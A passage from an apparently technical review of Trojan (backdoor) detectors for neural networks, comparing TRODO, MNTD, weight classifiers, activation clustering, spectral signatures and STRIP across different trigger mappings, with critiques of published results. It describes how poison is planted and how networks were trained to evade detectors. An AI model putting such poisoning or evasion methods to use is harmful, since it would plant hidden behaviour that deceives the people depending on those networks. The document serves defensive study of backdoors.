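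Both ε and the alarm threshold come from a surrogate, a clean network that the defender trains on other data. The limit ε is the smallest change that raises the surrogate's average confidence on distorted pictures to 0.5. For the threshold, Mirzaei and colleagues convert the surrogate's gain s for each picture to −ln(1 − s), fit a truncated normal distribution to these values, and calculate

τ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/50))

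where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the fitted curve. The largest of 50 values from a clean network should then stay below τ with a probability of 95%. For ResNet-18, a common network design, τ is 1.15, which corresponds to a gain of 0.68. The published pseudocode compares S itself with τ. That can't be correct, because S never exceeds 1, and the detector would call every network clean.

TRODO's threshold reflects how much single pictures vary in one clean network, but the detector uses it to judge the average for a different network, so the 95% doesn't guarantee a particular false-alarm rate. TRODO also needs the network's confidence to start low. If a Trojaned network's average confidence on the distorted pictures is already 40%, the average gain can't be more than 0.6, which is below the threshold.

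### TRODO's results for two mappings

Mirzaei and colleagues tested all-to-one and all-to-all Trojans on five datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs and celebrity faces. For each mapping and dataset, they used 160 clean networks and 160 Trojaned ones, with 20 Trojaned networks for each of eight kinds of trigger. They repeated the tests with adversarially trained networks. The table gives average accuracies over the five datasets for ResNet-18. FreeEagle looks for a class that the later layers of the network favour unusually strongly.

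| Detector | All-to-one, standard | All-to-one, adversarial | All-to-all, standard | All-to-all, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0 | 49.4 | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| ABS | 63.1 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 29.3 |
| PT-RED | 52.0 | 49.1 | 31.8 | 27.1 |
| K-Arm | 65.0 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 47.7 |
| FreeEagle | 76.3 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 55.4 |
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 62.1 | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| UMD | 75.4 | 58.0 | 76.1 | 57.7 |
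| TRODO-Zero | 79.4 | 77.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.3 | 87.5 | 86.1 |

The paper's headline accuracies, 90.7% for TRODO with clean data and 79.4% for TRODO-Zero without it, apply only to all-to-one Trojans in networks with standard training. For all-to-all Trojans, TRODO's accuracy is about three points lower, at 87.5%, and TRODO-Zero's is almost unchanged, at 79.2%. The differences between the mappings are equally small for two other network designs.

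Some of the other detectors' figures don't fit the described test. Mirzaei and colleagues report holding the false positive rate of ABS at 5%. With equal numbers of clean and Trojaned networks, ABS would then have an accuracy of at least 47.5% even if it missed every Trojan, but its all-to-all average is 30.4%. Either the false positive rate was much higher or "accuracy" means something else here. K-Arm's all-to-all figures are also identical to the decimal for two different network designs, in all ten columns. The large lead over other detectors is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

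It is also unclear how SIG, one of the eight attacks, could produce an all-to-all mapping. According to the paper, SIG adds stripes to training pictures without changing their labels. If correctly labeled pictures of every class had the stripes, nothing in the training would lead the network to associate the stripes with a wrong class.

The choice of outside data and the type of trigger changed TRODO's results more than the mapping did. For CIFAR-10 networks, its accuracy was 96.8% with outside data from STL-10, a set of similar photographs, and 78.7% with data from FashionMNIST. Accuracy across the eight triggers ranged from 78.8% to 100% on CIFAR-10.

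Mirzaei and colleagues also trained networks to evade TRODO. One method raised the networks' confidence on outside pictures and lowered it on ordinary ones, which reduced TRODO's accuracy by about five points under either mapping. A second aimed to make the network respond similarly to a picture before and after TRODO's change. It reduced accuracy by 3.6 points for all-to-one Trojans and by 11.6 points, to 75.9%, for all-to-all ones. However, the printed formula for this method rewards a larger difference between the responses rather than a smaller one, so it is unclear what the test measured. If the result holds, it is the strongest sign that the mapping affects TRODO's accuracy.

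### What adversarial training changes

Many detectors rely on small changes to the input, which adversarially trained networks resist. In the table, adversarial training lowered UMD's and MM-BD's accuracy on all-to-one attacks by about 17 points and TRODO's by only three. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that this training helps a network resist small changes to the kind of pictures it has seen, but much less to unfamiliar ones.

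The TRODO paper cites earlier measurements on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with a ROC-AUC of 0.735. Attacking both groups of pictures lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.174, far below chance. This confirms that unfamiliar pictures remain easy to manipulate, but it applies to clean networks too. TRODO also depends on Trojaned networks being easier to manipulate than clean ones, and only the detection results support that.

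The adversarial training in this benchmark was milder than in TrojAI's Round 3, with pixel changes of up to 2 steps out of 255 instead of 4 to 16. The next table compares accuracies on the TrojAI image rounds, with the first row from Edraki and colleagues and the others from Mirzaei and colleagues.

| Detector | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
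| Odyssey detector | 85.0 | 83.4 | 73.0 | 61.1 | – | – |
| TRODO | 86.2 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 61.3 |
| K-Arm | 91.3 | 90.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | – |
| MM-BD | 68.8 | 73.2 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 54.1 | 51.3 |

The Odyssey detector's accuracy fell by 22 points from Round 1 to Round 3. Edraki and colleagues blame the small number of clean pictures supplied with each network, which left only five per class to build the perturbation, and say adversarial training may also have changed the shape of the boundaries. The shortage of pictures may explain part of the fall between Rounds 1 and 2, although Round 2 also brought more classes and new triggers. But they used five pictures per class in both Rounds 2 and 3, so adversarial training, the main difference between those rounds, better explains the last 12 points of the fall. They acknowledge that a Trojan may not create the same dominant direction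 in a robust network. Training with random noise, another way to make networks more robust, also reduced the detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 98.7% to 84.6%.

TRODO lost only a point between Rounds 2 and 3, which fits its results on the other benchmark. But K-Arm gained three points, so adversarial training does not harm every detector that relies on small changes. It may even make planted triggers easier to find, as NIST's testers intended.

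TRODO's lead over earlier methods also disappears on TrojAI. K-Arm did better in Rounds 0, 1 and 3, and TRODO was ahead by only two points in Round 2 and one in Round 4. TRODO was clearly faster, though, taking about two minutes per network in Rounds 2 to 4, compared with about 27 for K-Arm. Small differences between the first row and the others mean little, because the two papers report different scores even for Neural Cleanse, 57.7% in one and 72.2% in the other for Round 1.

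### What each method needs

| | Odyssey detector | TRODO | TRODO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures for the task | 40 per class in most tests, plus others for the final check | A small set | None |
| Correct labels for those pictures | Yes | No | – |
| Other data | None | Tiny ImageNet for the surrogate | Tiny ImageNet for the surrogate and the test pictures |
| Other networks | None to run it, probably examples to choose ξ | A clean surrogate of the same design | A clean surrogate of the same design |

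All three need the network's weights because they calculate how the network's output changes when the input pixels change. None has to search every pair of classes, so they are practical for networks with many classes.

TRODO handles the problem of settings better, since a defender can train a surrogate without having any Trojaned networks. But Mirzaei and colleagues note that each new network design needs its own surrogate, which takes time. They also chose the target confidence of 0.5 by hand. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.0% to 81.0% when they used 0.6, but was 87.5% with 0.7, a pattern that a buyer couldn't have predicted.

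### Independence from the target, but not from the sources

Both detectors ignore which classes the misclassified pictures are assigned to. They still average over pictures of all classes, so the number of source classes should matter. Suppose the Odyssey detector recovered a trigger perfectly in a ten-class network, and the trigger affected only its source classes. The error rate would be about 100% for an all-to-all Trojan and 90% for an all-to-one Trojan, but 20% for a 2-to-2 Trojan and 10% for a one-to-one Trojan. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the detector would miss the last two.

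The same dilution affects TRODO. If the gain were 0.85 for distorted pictures of source classes and 0.50 for the rest, the average gain would be 0.85 for an all-to-all Trojan but only 0.57 for a 2-to-2 Trojan. At least six of the ten classes would have to be sources for the average to pass 0.68. Mirzaei and colleagues offer a supporting theorem, which shows that poisoning makes a simple network more sensitive to small changes, but it assumes that every poisoned picture has the same target, so it doesn't cover many-to-many mappings.

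Trojans in real networks may be easier to detect than this calculation suggests, because collateral damage spreads the trigger's effect to other classes. The Odyssey detector found 69% of the Trojans, with an overall accuracy of 75.6%, in a public collection of Tiny ImageNet networks that, according to Edraki and colleagues, contains only one-to-one mappings. A single source class out of 200 could not produce an error rate near 50% by itself. TRODO's score of 82.8% in TrojAI's Round 4, where the described triggers have one source class each, is also evidence against a strong dilution effect.

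The tests of partial many-to-many mappings are much more limited. In the mixed networks of Edraki and colleagues, some classes are not attacked. The detector found 71 to 98% of these networks, but the results don't show how accuracy changes with the number of source classes. TRODO's benchmark has no partial mappings. Neither paper tests attacks like the 2-to-2, 5-to-5 and 8-to-8 ones on which Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with other detectors.

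A defender could reduce the dilution by calculating the error rate or confidence gain separately for each class and using the highest value. A 2-to-2 Trojan would then stand out as clearly as an all-to-all one. But a clean network with one naturally vulnerable class would stand out too, so the threshold would have to rise, and the detector might miss some of the all-to-all Trojans it now finds.

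## Do classifiers trained on example networks carry over to new mappings?

The Odyssey detector and TRODO use handwritten detection rules, with other networks used at most to choose settings. A meta-classifier is an ordinary classifier that learns its detection rule from whole networks, some clean and some Trojaned. Its designer doesn't have to specify how many target classes a Trojan has. But if every Trojan in the training examples has only one target class, the meta-classifier may learn to rely on a sign that Trojans with ten targets don't show.

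A classifier takes each network as a list of numbers, which can be either the network's weights or its outputs on a fixed set of inputs, called queries.

### Choosing the queries

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, present MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), which uses queries:

1. Train many "shadow" networks for the same task as the suspect network, half of them clean and half with simulated Trojans.
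2. Give each shadow network f_i the same k queries and join its outputs into one list, R_i(X) = [f_i(x₁), …, f_i(x_k)]. With ten queries and ten classes, the list has 100 numbers.
3. Train a small two-layer network, META, to recognise the Trojaned shadow networks from these lists, and adjust the queries at the same time:

   minimise over X and θ: Σ L(META(R_i(X); θ), b_i)

4. Give the finished queries to the suspect network and pass its answers to META.

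Here X is the set of queries, θ holds META's weights, b_i is 1 for a Trojaned network and 0 for a clean one, and L is the cross-entropy penalty. The queries start as random noise. Training calculates how a small change to any pixel would affect the penalty, and uses this to gradually turn the noise into inputs on which clean and Trojaned networks produce different outputs. Universal Litmus Patterns (2020) likewise learns a few test images together with the classifier that processes the outputs.

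MNTD needs the suspect network's outputs but not its weights. In the main tests, the defender had 2% of the original training data and trained 4,096 shadow networks. These were much less accurate than the networks under test (39% compared with 61% on CIFAR-10). For handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card, and each check then took less than 3 milliseconds.

### Ten mappings out of ten billion

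To simulate Trojans, Xu and colleagues change a picture x and its label y as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α)t + αx)

y′ = y_t

The mask m sets the trigger's shape and position, t is its pattern, α its transparency and y_t the target class. Each shadow network gets its own random combination of these settings, so the triggers vary widely, and the number of poisoned images equals 5 to 50% of the clean data. But the procedure picks images to poison regardless of class and gives them all the same label, so every simulated Trojan is all-to-one. For ten classes, the training covers ten of the roughly ten billion possible mappings.

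Xu and colleagues then tested MNTD on cyclic all-to-all Trojans, which were not in its training set. The table gives ROC-AUC in per cent and compares these Trojans with single-target ones that also used a small patch or its equivalent. The electricity task classifies customers as households or businesses from their meter readings, so its all-to-all Trojan swaps the two labels. The "clean only" version of MNTD trains only on clean networks and flags networks that differ from them.

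| Detector | Digits, one target | Digits, all-to-all | CIFAR-10, one target | CIFAR-10, all-to-all | Electricity, one target | Electricity, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | 99.77 | 99.95 | 91.95 | 98.62 | 98.10 | 100.00 |
| MNTD, clean only | 61.63 | 97.09 | 63.99 | 70.38 | 94.36 | 99.98 |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.43 | 51.46 | 53.71 | 52.34 | – | – |

MNTD detected Trojans with the unfamiliar mapping better than those with the mapping it had trained on. For CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the attack settings and changed only the mapping, so the trigger can't explain the rise from 91.95% to 98.62%. The clean-only version, which isn't trained on any mapping, also did better on all-to-all Trojans. This suggests that all-to-all Trojans changed the networks' behaviour more than single-target Trojans did. One possible but untested reason is that the CIFAR-10 networks were weak to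 begin with, and a Trojan that must combine the trigger with the class may have disturbed them more.

### The same method, with no detections

Xiang and colleagues included MNTD in their comparison on 280 attacked networks and also trained it on all-to-one Trojans only. The table gives the percentage of Trojaned networks MNTD flagged, with the same partial mappings as before.

| Pictures | All-to-one | Small partial | Medium partial | Large partial | Random all-to-all |
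|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45 | 65 | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Imagenette | 55 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 40 |

MNTD missed all 40 random all-to-all Trojans on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The 98.62% is a ROC-AUC, which covers every possible threshold, while Xiang and colleagues chose one threshold that kept the false positive rate at 5%. With 30 clean networks, that allows one or two false alarms. A detector that flagged networks at random at this rate would also flag none of 20 Trojaned networks in 36% of such tests, so a score of zero means that MNTD had little or no useful information about these Trojans, not that it consistently mistook them for clean networks.

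The choice of measure explains only a small part of the gap, so something else must have changed between the two experiments. If the scores of clean and Trojaned networks followed normal distributions with equal spread, a ROC-AUC of 98.62% would correspond to a detection rate of about 93% at a 5% false positive rate.

Xiang and colleagues attribute MNTD's weak results to the shadow networks having a different architecture from the networks under test. The weak results on all-to-one Trojans support this explanation, because the training examples included that mapping. Xu and colleagues also tested MNTD on an unfamiliar architecture and got ROC-AUCs between 81 and 90% on a two-class task, cats and dogs. But they trained MNTD on five architectures before testing it on a sixth. Xiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks also had much higher clean accuracy than Xu and colleagues' networks, about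 93% compared with 61%.

Architecture can't be the whole explanation either, because it was the same in every column of the table. On CIFAR-10, MNTD found 9 of 20 all-to-one Trojans and none of the 20 all-to-all ones, a difference that would occur by chance in only about one in 800 such comparisons. The all-to-all networks didn't have less poison, since each source class had 300 poisoned pictures under every mapping. The mapping therefore seems to matter when the example networks also differ from the suspect network in other ways. Imagenette doesn't show the same drop, but its all-to-all result comes from ten networks with only one type of trigger.

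A third result for MNTD lies between these extremes. When Edraki and colleagues trained it on 80% of their CIFAR-10 networks in Odysseus, it reached an accuracy of 92.5%. Training and test networks came from the same collection, with the same three types of mapping. The three experiments thus answer different questions:

| | Cyclic test by Xu and colleagues | X-to-X comparison | Odysseus |
|---|---|---|---|
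| Mappings in training | All-to-one | All-to-one | Those of the collection |
| Mappings in the test | Cyclic all-to-all | All-to-one, partial, random all-to-all | Those of the collection |
| Network designs | Same in training and test | Different | Same collection |
| Measure | ROC-AUC | Detections at 5% false positives | Accuracy |

The Odysseus result shows that MNTD can learn several mappings from examples, but it doesn't show that MNTD can recognise a mapping it has never seen. The cyclic test is the only one that changes the mapping while keeping the network design the same, and MNTD passed it.

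An attacker who knows META and its queries can also train a network to evade detection by adding META's score to the training loss. This always worked in Xu and colleagues' tests. To counter it, they give META random weights, keep those weights secret and tune only the queries. This version had an average ROC-AUC of about 89% against attackers who trained their networks against a random META of their own.

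### Comparing networks weight by weight

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, dispense with queries and treat every weight as a feature. Their classifier is a logistic regression, which computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

where z is the list of the suspect network's prepared weights, w says how much each one counts, b is a constant and p is the probability of a Trojan. Geometrically, it looks for a flat surface with the clean networks on one side and the Trojaned ones on the other.

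A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, so the method first narrows them down. Weights come in blocks, called tensors, such as all the weights of one layer. The method keeps the 25 tensors that best separate clean from Trojaned networks in trial runs. Within these it ranks each weight k by

σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|

where AUC_k is the ROC-AUC of a detector that uses this weight alone, and keeps the top 1,000.

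Choosing weights this way can be misleading. Round 11 of TrojAI supplied 288 training networks in three designs, or about 96 per design. If 96 networks, half of them labelled as Trojaned, were each given ten million random numbers unrelated to the labels, the number that best predicted the labels would reach a ROC-AUC of around 0.8 by chance. Only a test on further networks can show whether the chosen weights predict which networks are Trojaned.

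The weights of different networks must also be comparable. Huster and colleagues deal with this in two ways, depending on how training began:

- **Networks with a common starting point.** Most TrojAI networks began as copies of a public pre-trained network. The method subtracts the weights of that network, which leaves the changes made by later training, and divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Subtraction alone would shift all networks equally and make no difference to whether a flat surface can separate them.
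- **Networks trained from random weights.** The units inside a layer can swap places without any effect on what the network computes, as long as their connections move with them. One network may therefore have the weights 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1 where an equivalent one has 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Sorting the values in each tensor turns both lists into −0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, at the cost of losing their positions.

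In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose networks started from random weights, sorting raised ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits, from 0.71 to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. For CIFAR-100, ROC-AUC was 1.0 with or without sorting. On the pre-trained networks of Round 11, sorting lowered ROC-AUC for all three designs, in one case from 1.0 to 0.80.

The next table gives the results of the unsorted version on TrojAI's test server, beside the best figures of any competing method.

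| Round | Task | Linear classifier, ROC-AUC | Linear classifier, cross-entropy | Best competitor, ROC-AUC | Best competitor, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
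| 16 | Simulated agents | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

These results are strong for such a simple method, especially since Huster and colleagues used the same procedure in every round while competitors generally adapted theirs. None of the results involves a many-to-many mapping, and neither does the 2022 challenge.

### What the weights reveal

It is unclear what the linear classifier has learned. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of the weights did not help distinguish Trojaned from clean networks in Round 11, although one might expect Trojaned networks to have larger weights because a small trigger must have a strong effect. A classifier that received the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time. The weights therefore contain information about the Trojan, but no theory explains where in the weights to find it, so there is no basis for predicting whether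 another mapping would leave the same trace.

A small example shows how transfer could fail. Suppose that, for two selected weights, many-to-one networks differ from clean ones by (1, 0.5) on average and many-to-many networks by (−1, 1.5). A linear classifier with coefficients (1, 0.5) scores many-to-one networks 1.25 higher than clean ones on average, but many-to-many networks 0.25 lower, so it rates the many-to-many networks as less likely to contain a Trojan than clean ones. With coefficients (0.5, 1), both kinds score 1 higher than clean networks. Training on both kinds gives a reason to prefer the second classifier, but training on many-to-one networks alone does not.

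Opposite shifts of this kind are plausible, since the two mappings moved the average margin of the CIFAR-10 networks in Odysseus in opposite directions. It is unknown whether any weights behave the same way.

### Where weight analysis worked in TrojAI

Several TrojAI teams examined the networks' weights. Reese and colleagues judge this approach to be fast and to work best on small networks with good reference examples. One team gave a standard classifier simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the mean, extremes and norms. The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds and at least 0.95 in Rounds 14 to 16, but 0.75 in Round 13 and 0.72 in the third malware round.

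The choice of features mattered greatly. In Round 11, where the linear classifier reached 0.99, another team's histograms of weights and eigenvalues reached only 0.68. The same team reached 0.90 by analysing how the weights would have to change in response to pictures with a trigger, but a buyer would not have such pictures.

Weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a large network can spread a Trojan over many tiny changes, none of which stands out, while a small network must make larger changes to fewer weights. The effect depends on capacity relative to the task, since a large network with an easy task has many weights it doesn't need. Their example of the decline compares networks that shared a dataset and trigger type, but they warn that size was not the only difference. Larger networks also produce more features, so the classifier needs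 more examples, and Trojans are easier to see in some architectures than in others.

These causes are hard to separate in round 9. It had nine combinations of text task and architecture but only 210 training networks, about 23 for each linear classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test networks to the training data, the average ROC-AUC on the holdout networks was 0.77. On question answering, the hardest task, detection was still worst for RoBERTa, the most complex of the three architectures.

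### When a detector fits one round too closely

Round 13 most clearly shows the risk of relying on example networks. Its test networks differed from its training networks in their triggers and in other ways, and the linear classifier scored 0.52, down from 0.96 on the earlier object detection round. The classifier's cross-entropy was 1.14, far worse than the 0.693 it would have got by always answering 0.5, so it was confidently wrong. The only method on the leaderboard to exceed 0.8 used trigger inversion.

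Reese and colleagues conclude that a weight classifier needs a large and varied set of clean and Trojaned example networks to avoid overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of those networks instead of signs of Trojans. They also found that methods developed for images often failed on text until the teams reworked them.

A classifier trained on networks with one trigger can sometimes detect Trojans that use another. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on FashionMNIST with either a checkerboard or a faint watermark as the trigger, then trained a classifier on networks with one trigger and tested it on networks with the other. The ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorted weights, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting.

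The paper doesn't state the mapping, but the success rates suggest a single target class. The attacks worked on 100% of triggered pictures, although the networks classified only 90 to 93% of clean pictures correctly. An all-to-all Trojan normally can't reach 100%, because its target depends on the true class, which the network has to recognise first. The experiment therefore supports the claim that classifiers carry over to new triggers, but it doesn't show whether they carry over to new mappings.

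### The experiment that would settle it

Neither Huster and colleagues nor Reese and colleagues, in their account of weight analysis, report training a weight classifier on many-to-one networks and testing it on many-to-many ones. MNTD's cyclic test is the nearest equivalent, but it uses networks' outputs instead of their weights. Odysseus contains both kinds of network and could be used for a first attempt. However, its roughly 500 Trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, if split evenly across three mapping types and four architectures, would give only about 40 per combination. Huster and colleagues found that their method generally needs about 50 training networks, including clean ones, so a trial is feasible but would leave few networks for testing.

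A purpose-built experiment could use one architecture on CIFAR-10:

1. **Training set.** Train 200 clean networks and 200 all-to-one networks, with random triggers and targets. Give the clean networks the same triggers on correctly labelled pictures, so that the classifier can't succeed just by noticing that a network has seen a trigger.
2. **Test sets.** Train 100 new clean networks and 100 for each of several mappings: all-to-one, one-to-one, 2-to-2, 5-to-5 and random all-to-all. Draw the triggers from the same range and keep the number of poisoned pictures per network constant. Repeat with a constant number per source class, since the two can't both stay fixed.
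3. **Comparison classifiers.** Train one classifier on each of the other mappings and one on a mixture, using equally large training sets.
4. **Scoring.** Report ROC-AUC for each mapping, and the detection rate at a threshold set on separate clean networks.

The comparison classifiers help explain a failure. Suppose the all-to-one classifier scores 0.95 on new all-to-one networks but 0.55 on all-to-all ones. If a classifier trained on all-to-all networks scores 0.95 on new all-to-all networks, their weights show a Trojan in a different way, and a buyer could fix the problem by adding all-to-all networks to the training set. If that classifier also scores 0.55, this kind of weight analysis can't detect all-to-all Trojans. If the all-to-one classifier scores well below 0.5 on all-to-all networks, the weight patterns that indicate a Trojan in all-to-one networks tend to indicate a clean network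 in all-to-all ones.

Repeating the test on a second architecture, first with the mapping the classifier was trained on and then with a new one, would distinguish between the two explanations for MNTD's zeros. Running MNTD on the same networks would show whether a classifier trained on networks' answers to queries carries over better than one trained on their weights.

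## What does the mapping change for detectors that inspect training data or live inputs?

A buyer with only the finished network has no examples of the trigger, but whoever holds the training set has some among thousands of clean pictures, and whoever operates the network may receive one at any time. All-to-all poison can be easier to find in training data than all-to-one poison. The mapping also matters for live inputs, because the best-known test relies on a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture.

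### How much poison each label receives

CIFAR-10's training set has ten classes of 5,000 pictures each. If an attacker adds the trigger to 500 pictures from each source class and changes their labels, an all-to-one attack moves 500 pictures from each of nine classes to the target, whose label then covers 5,000 clean pictures and 4,500 poisoned ones. A cyclic all-to-all attack replaces 500 pictures in every class with 500 from another, so each label still covers 5,000.

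| Mapping | Labels with poison | Pictures under each such label | Poisoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 | 5,500 | 500 | 9% |
| Five-to-one | 1 | 7,500 | 2,500 | 33% |
| All-to-one | 1 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 47% |
| Cyclic all-to-all | 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |

The all-to-one share also grows with the number of classes. If the attacker poisons a fraction f of each source class and all K classes start at the same size, the share is f(K − 1) / (1 + f(K − 1)). With f at 10%, the share is 50% at 11 classes and 81% at 43, whereas under the cyclic rule it stays at 10%.

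Someone who expects classes of equal size could spot this all-to-one attack by counting labels, since the target class has 9,500 images and every other class has 4,500. Counting would not reveal the cyclic attack, which leaves all ten classes at 5,000. But the cyclic attack gives each label a small group of images from another class, which suits a detection method that examines one label at a time.

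### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network can give two pictures the same label for different reasons. A clean 1 has the features of a 1, while a poisoned picture labelled "1" may have the features of a 0 plus the trigger. Their method looks for this difference inside the network:

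1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the activity of the last hidden layer.
3. Group the records by label and compress each record to ten numbers.
4. Split each group into two clusters with k-means, which finds two centres and assigns every record to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means also splits clean classes in two. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for it:

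- **Relative size.** The defender assumes a maximum share of poison and flags any cluster smaller than that. Clean classes mostly split fairly evenly, and 70 to 30 at worst.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how clearly the two clusters separate. If it exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poison.
- **Reclassification.** The defender trains a new network without the cluster and lets it label the removed pictures. If more of them go to some other class than keep their given label, the cluster counts as poison.

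The relative-size test would miss the all-to-one attack in the example because the attack's target class should split about 47 to 53, the same split as the clean zeros in the tests by Chen and colleagues. An all-to-one attack enters the range of clean splits at about 240 poisoned pictures per source class, while a cyclic attack needs 1,500. The silhouette test fails for a different reason. Once poison makes up more than half of a label, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and the defender deletes the wrong pictures.

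The main experiment on handwritten digits used the cyclic mapping. At 10% poison, clustering put 99.97% of the pictures in the right group, and the results were nearly the same at 15% and 33%. Clustering the raw pixels put only 58.6% in the right group. Reclassification also revealed the mapping, because the new network assigned 90 to 98% of the removed pictures to their true source class for the six digit labels that Chen and colleagues report.

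The silhouette scores of those six labels ranged from 0.10 to 0.33, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 for clean classes. A fixed threshold therefore catches most of them. Neural Cleanse's outlier rule, which compares classes with one another, would flag only the label that scored 0.33.

The clustering was also accurate when the poison under one label came from several source classes, reaching 99.9% when triggered 4s, 5s and 6s shared a target. But Chen and colleagues didn't test nine source classes, or a poisoned share close to half.

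All of this evidence comes from small networks and easily visible triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean pictures separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tao and colleagues tried activation clustering on validation pictures with and without natural triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers. These results suggest that a threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 would raise false alarms elsewhere, though they don't show the method failing at its own task, because a natural Trojan has no poisoned training pictures to find.

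### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine each label's pictures inside the network, but give every picture a score instead of forming clusters. Let h_i be the list of numbers that a late layer produces for picture i, h̄ the average of these lists for the label, and v the direction in which they vary most. The score is

τ_i = ((h_i − h̄) · v)²

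The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures per label, removes 1.5 times that number of the highest-scoring pictures from every label, and trains a new network on the rest.

This works if the gap between clean and poisoned pictures accounts for much of the variation. When Tran and colleagues added triggered cars to the pictures labelled "cat", the largest singular value, the one for v, rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

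The scores depend strongly on the share of pictures that are poisoned. Suppose this share is ε, and the averages of the clean and poisoned groups lie a distance D apart along v. The overall average then lies εD from the clean average and (1 − ε)D from the poisoned one. When 10% of the pictures are poisoned, the squared distances are 0.01D² and 0.81D², so a typical poisoned picture scores 81 times as high as a typical clean one. At 47%, they are 0.22D² and 0.28D², a ratio of about 1.3. Above half, the clean pictures score higher.

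The theoretical guarantee weakens in the same way. It requires ε below one half and a squared gap of at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² bounds the variance within each group in any direction. Some threshold then puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. This bound is useful with 10% poison, but with 47% it allows almost half of each group to be misplaced.

The number of pictures a defender should remove also depends on the mapping. A defender who assumes 500 poisoned pictures per label removes 750 from each. In the cyclic example, this could remove all the poison, along with 250 clean pictures per class. In the all-to-one example, at least 3,750 poisoned pictures remain. Assuming 4,500 instead would mean removing 6,750 pictures from every label, but nine of the ten labels have only 4,500.

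Tran and colleagues tested single pairs of source and target classes on CIFAR-10. With as few as 250 poisoned images, the network misclassified about 90% of images containing the trigger. After suspect images were removed and the network was retrained, its misclassification rate was within one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. Each label in a cyclic attack also receives poison from only one source class, so the method should carry over, but these experiments did not test a single trigger that maps to ten labels. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for networks that many participants train together on their own data, still explains spectral signatures in terms of a single target label.

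### A fixed amount of poison

The comparison changes if the attacker can poison only 500 pictures in total. In an all-to-one attack, these make up 9% of the pictures under the target label, while a cyclic attack puts 50 under each label, or 1%. By the formula above, the cyclic attack needs a gap about three times as wide before the guarantee applies. The Trojan would be better hidden but weaker, since an all-to-all attack with so few examples per pair is often unreliable.

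Li and colleagues plotted the internal representations of triggered pictures, for a network with their ten triggers, using t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a plane. The pictures clustered by trigger when all triggers shared a target, but formed "no meaningful clusters" under the cyclic rule. The plot colours pictures by trigger, and under the cyclic rule each trigger's pictures belong to ten target classes. Activation clustering has the easier task of separating triggered from clean pictures under one label, so the plot does not show that all-to-all poison is hard to cluster whatever its amount.

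### Blending live inputs

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) needs no training data. It tests each incoming picture by making copies, usually 100, and blending each copy with a different clean picture. An ordinary network should be unsure how to classify a blend of an 8 and a 5. If the 8 has an all-to-one trigger that survives the blending, a Trojaned network still confidently returns the target class.

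The measure of uncertainty is the average entropy over the N blends:

H = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_i y_{n,i} log₂ y_{n,i}

where y_{n,i} is the probability that the network gives class i for blend n. An entropy of zero means complete confidence. STRIP flags the picture if H falls below a threshold, which the defender sets so that, for example, 1% of clean pictures fall below it.

The next table uses invented probabilities for a single blend of an 8 and a 5.

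| Trigger on the 8 | Network's output | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% "8", 40% "5" | 0.97 |
| All-to-one, target 7 | 99% "7", 1% "8" | 0.08 |
| Cyclic all-to-all | 60% "9", 40% "6" | 0.97 |

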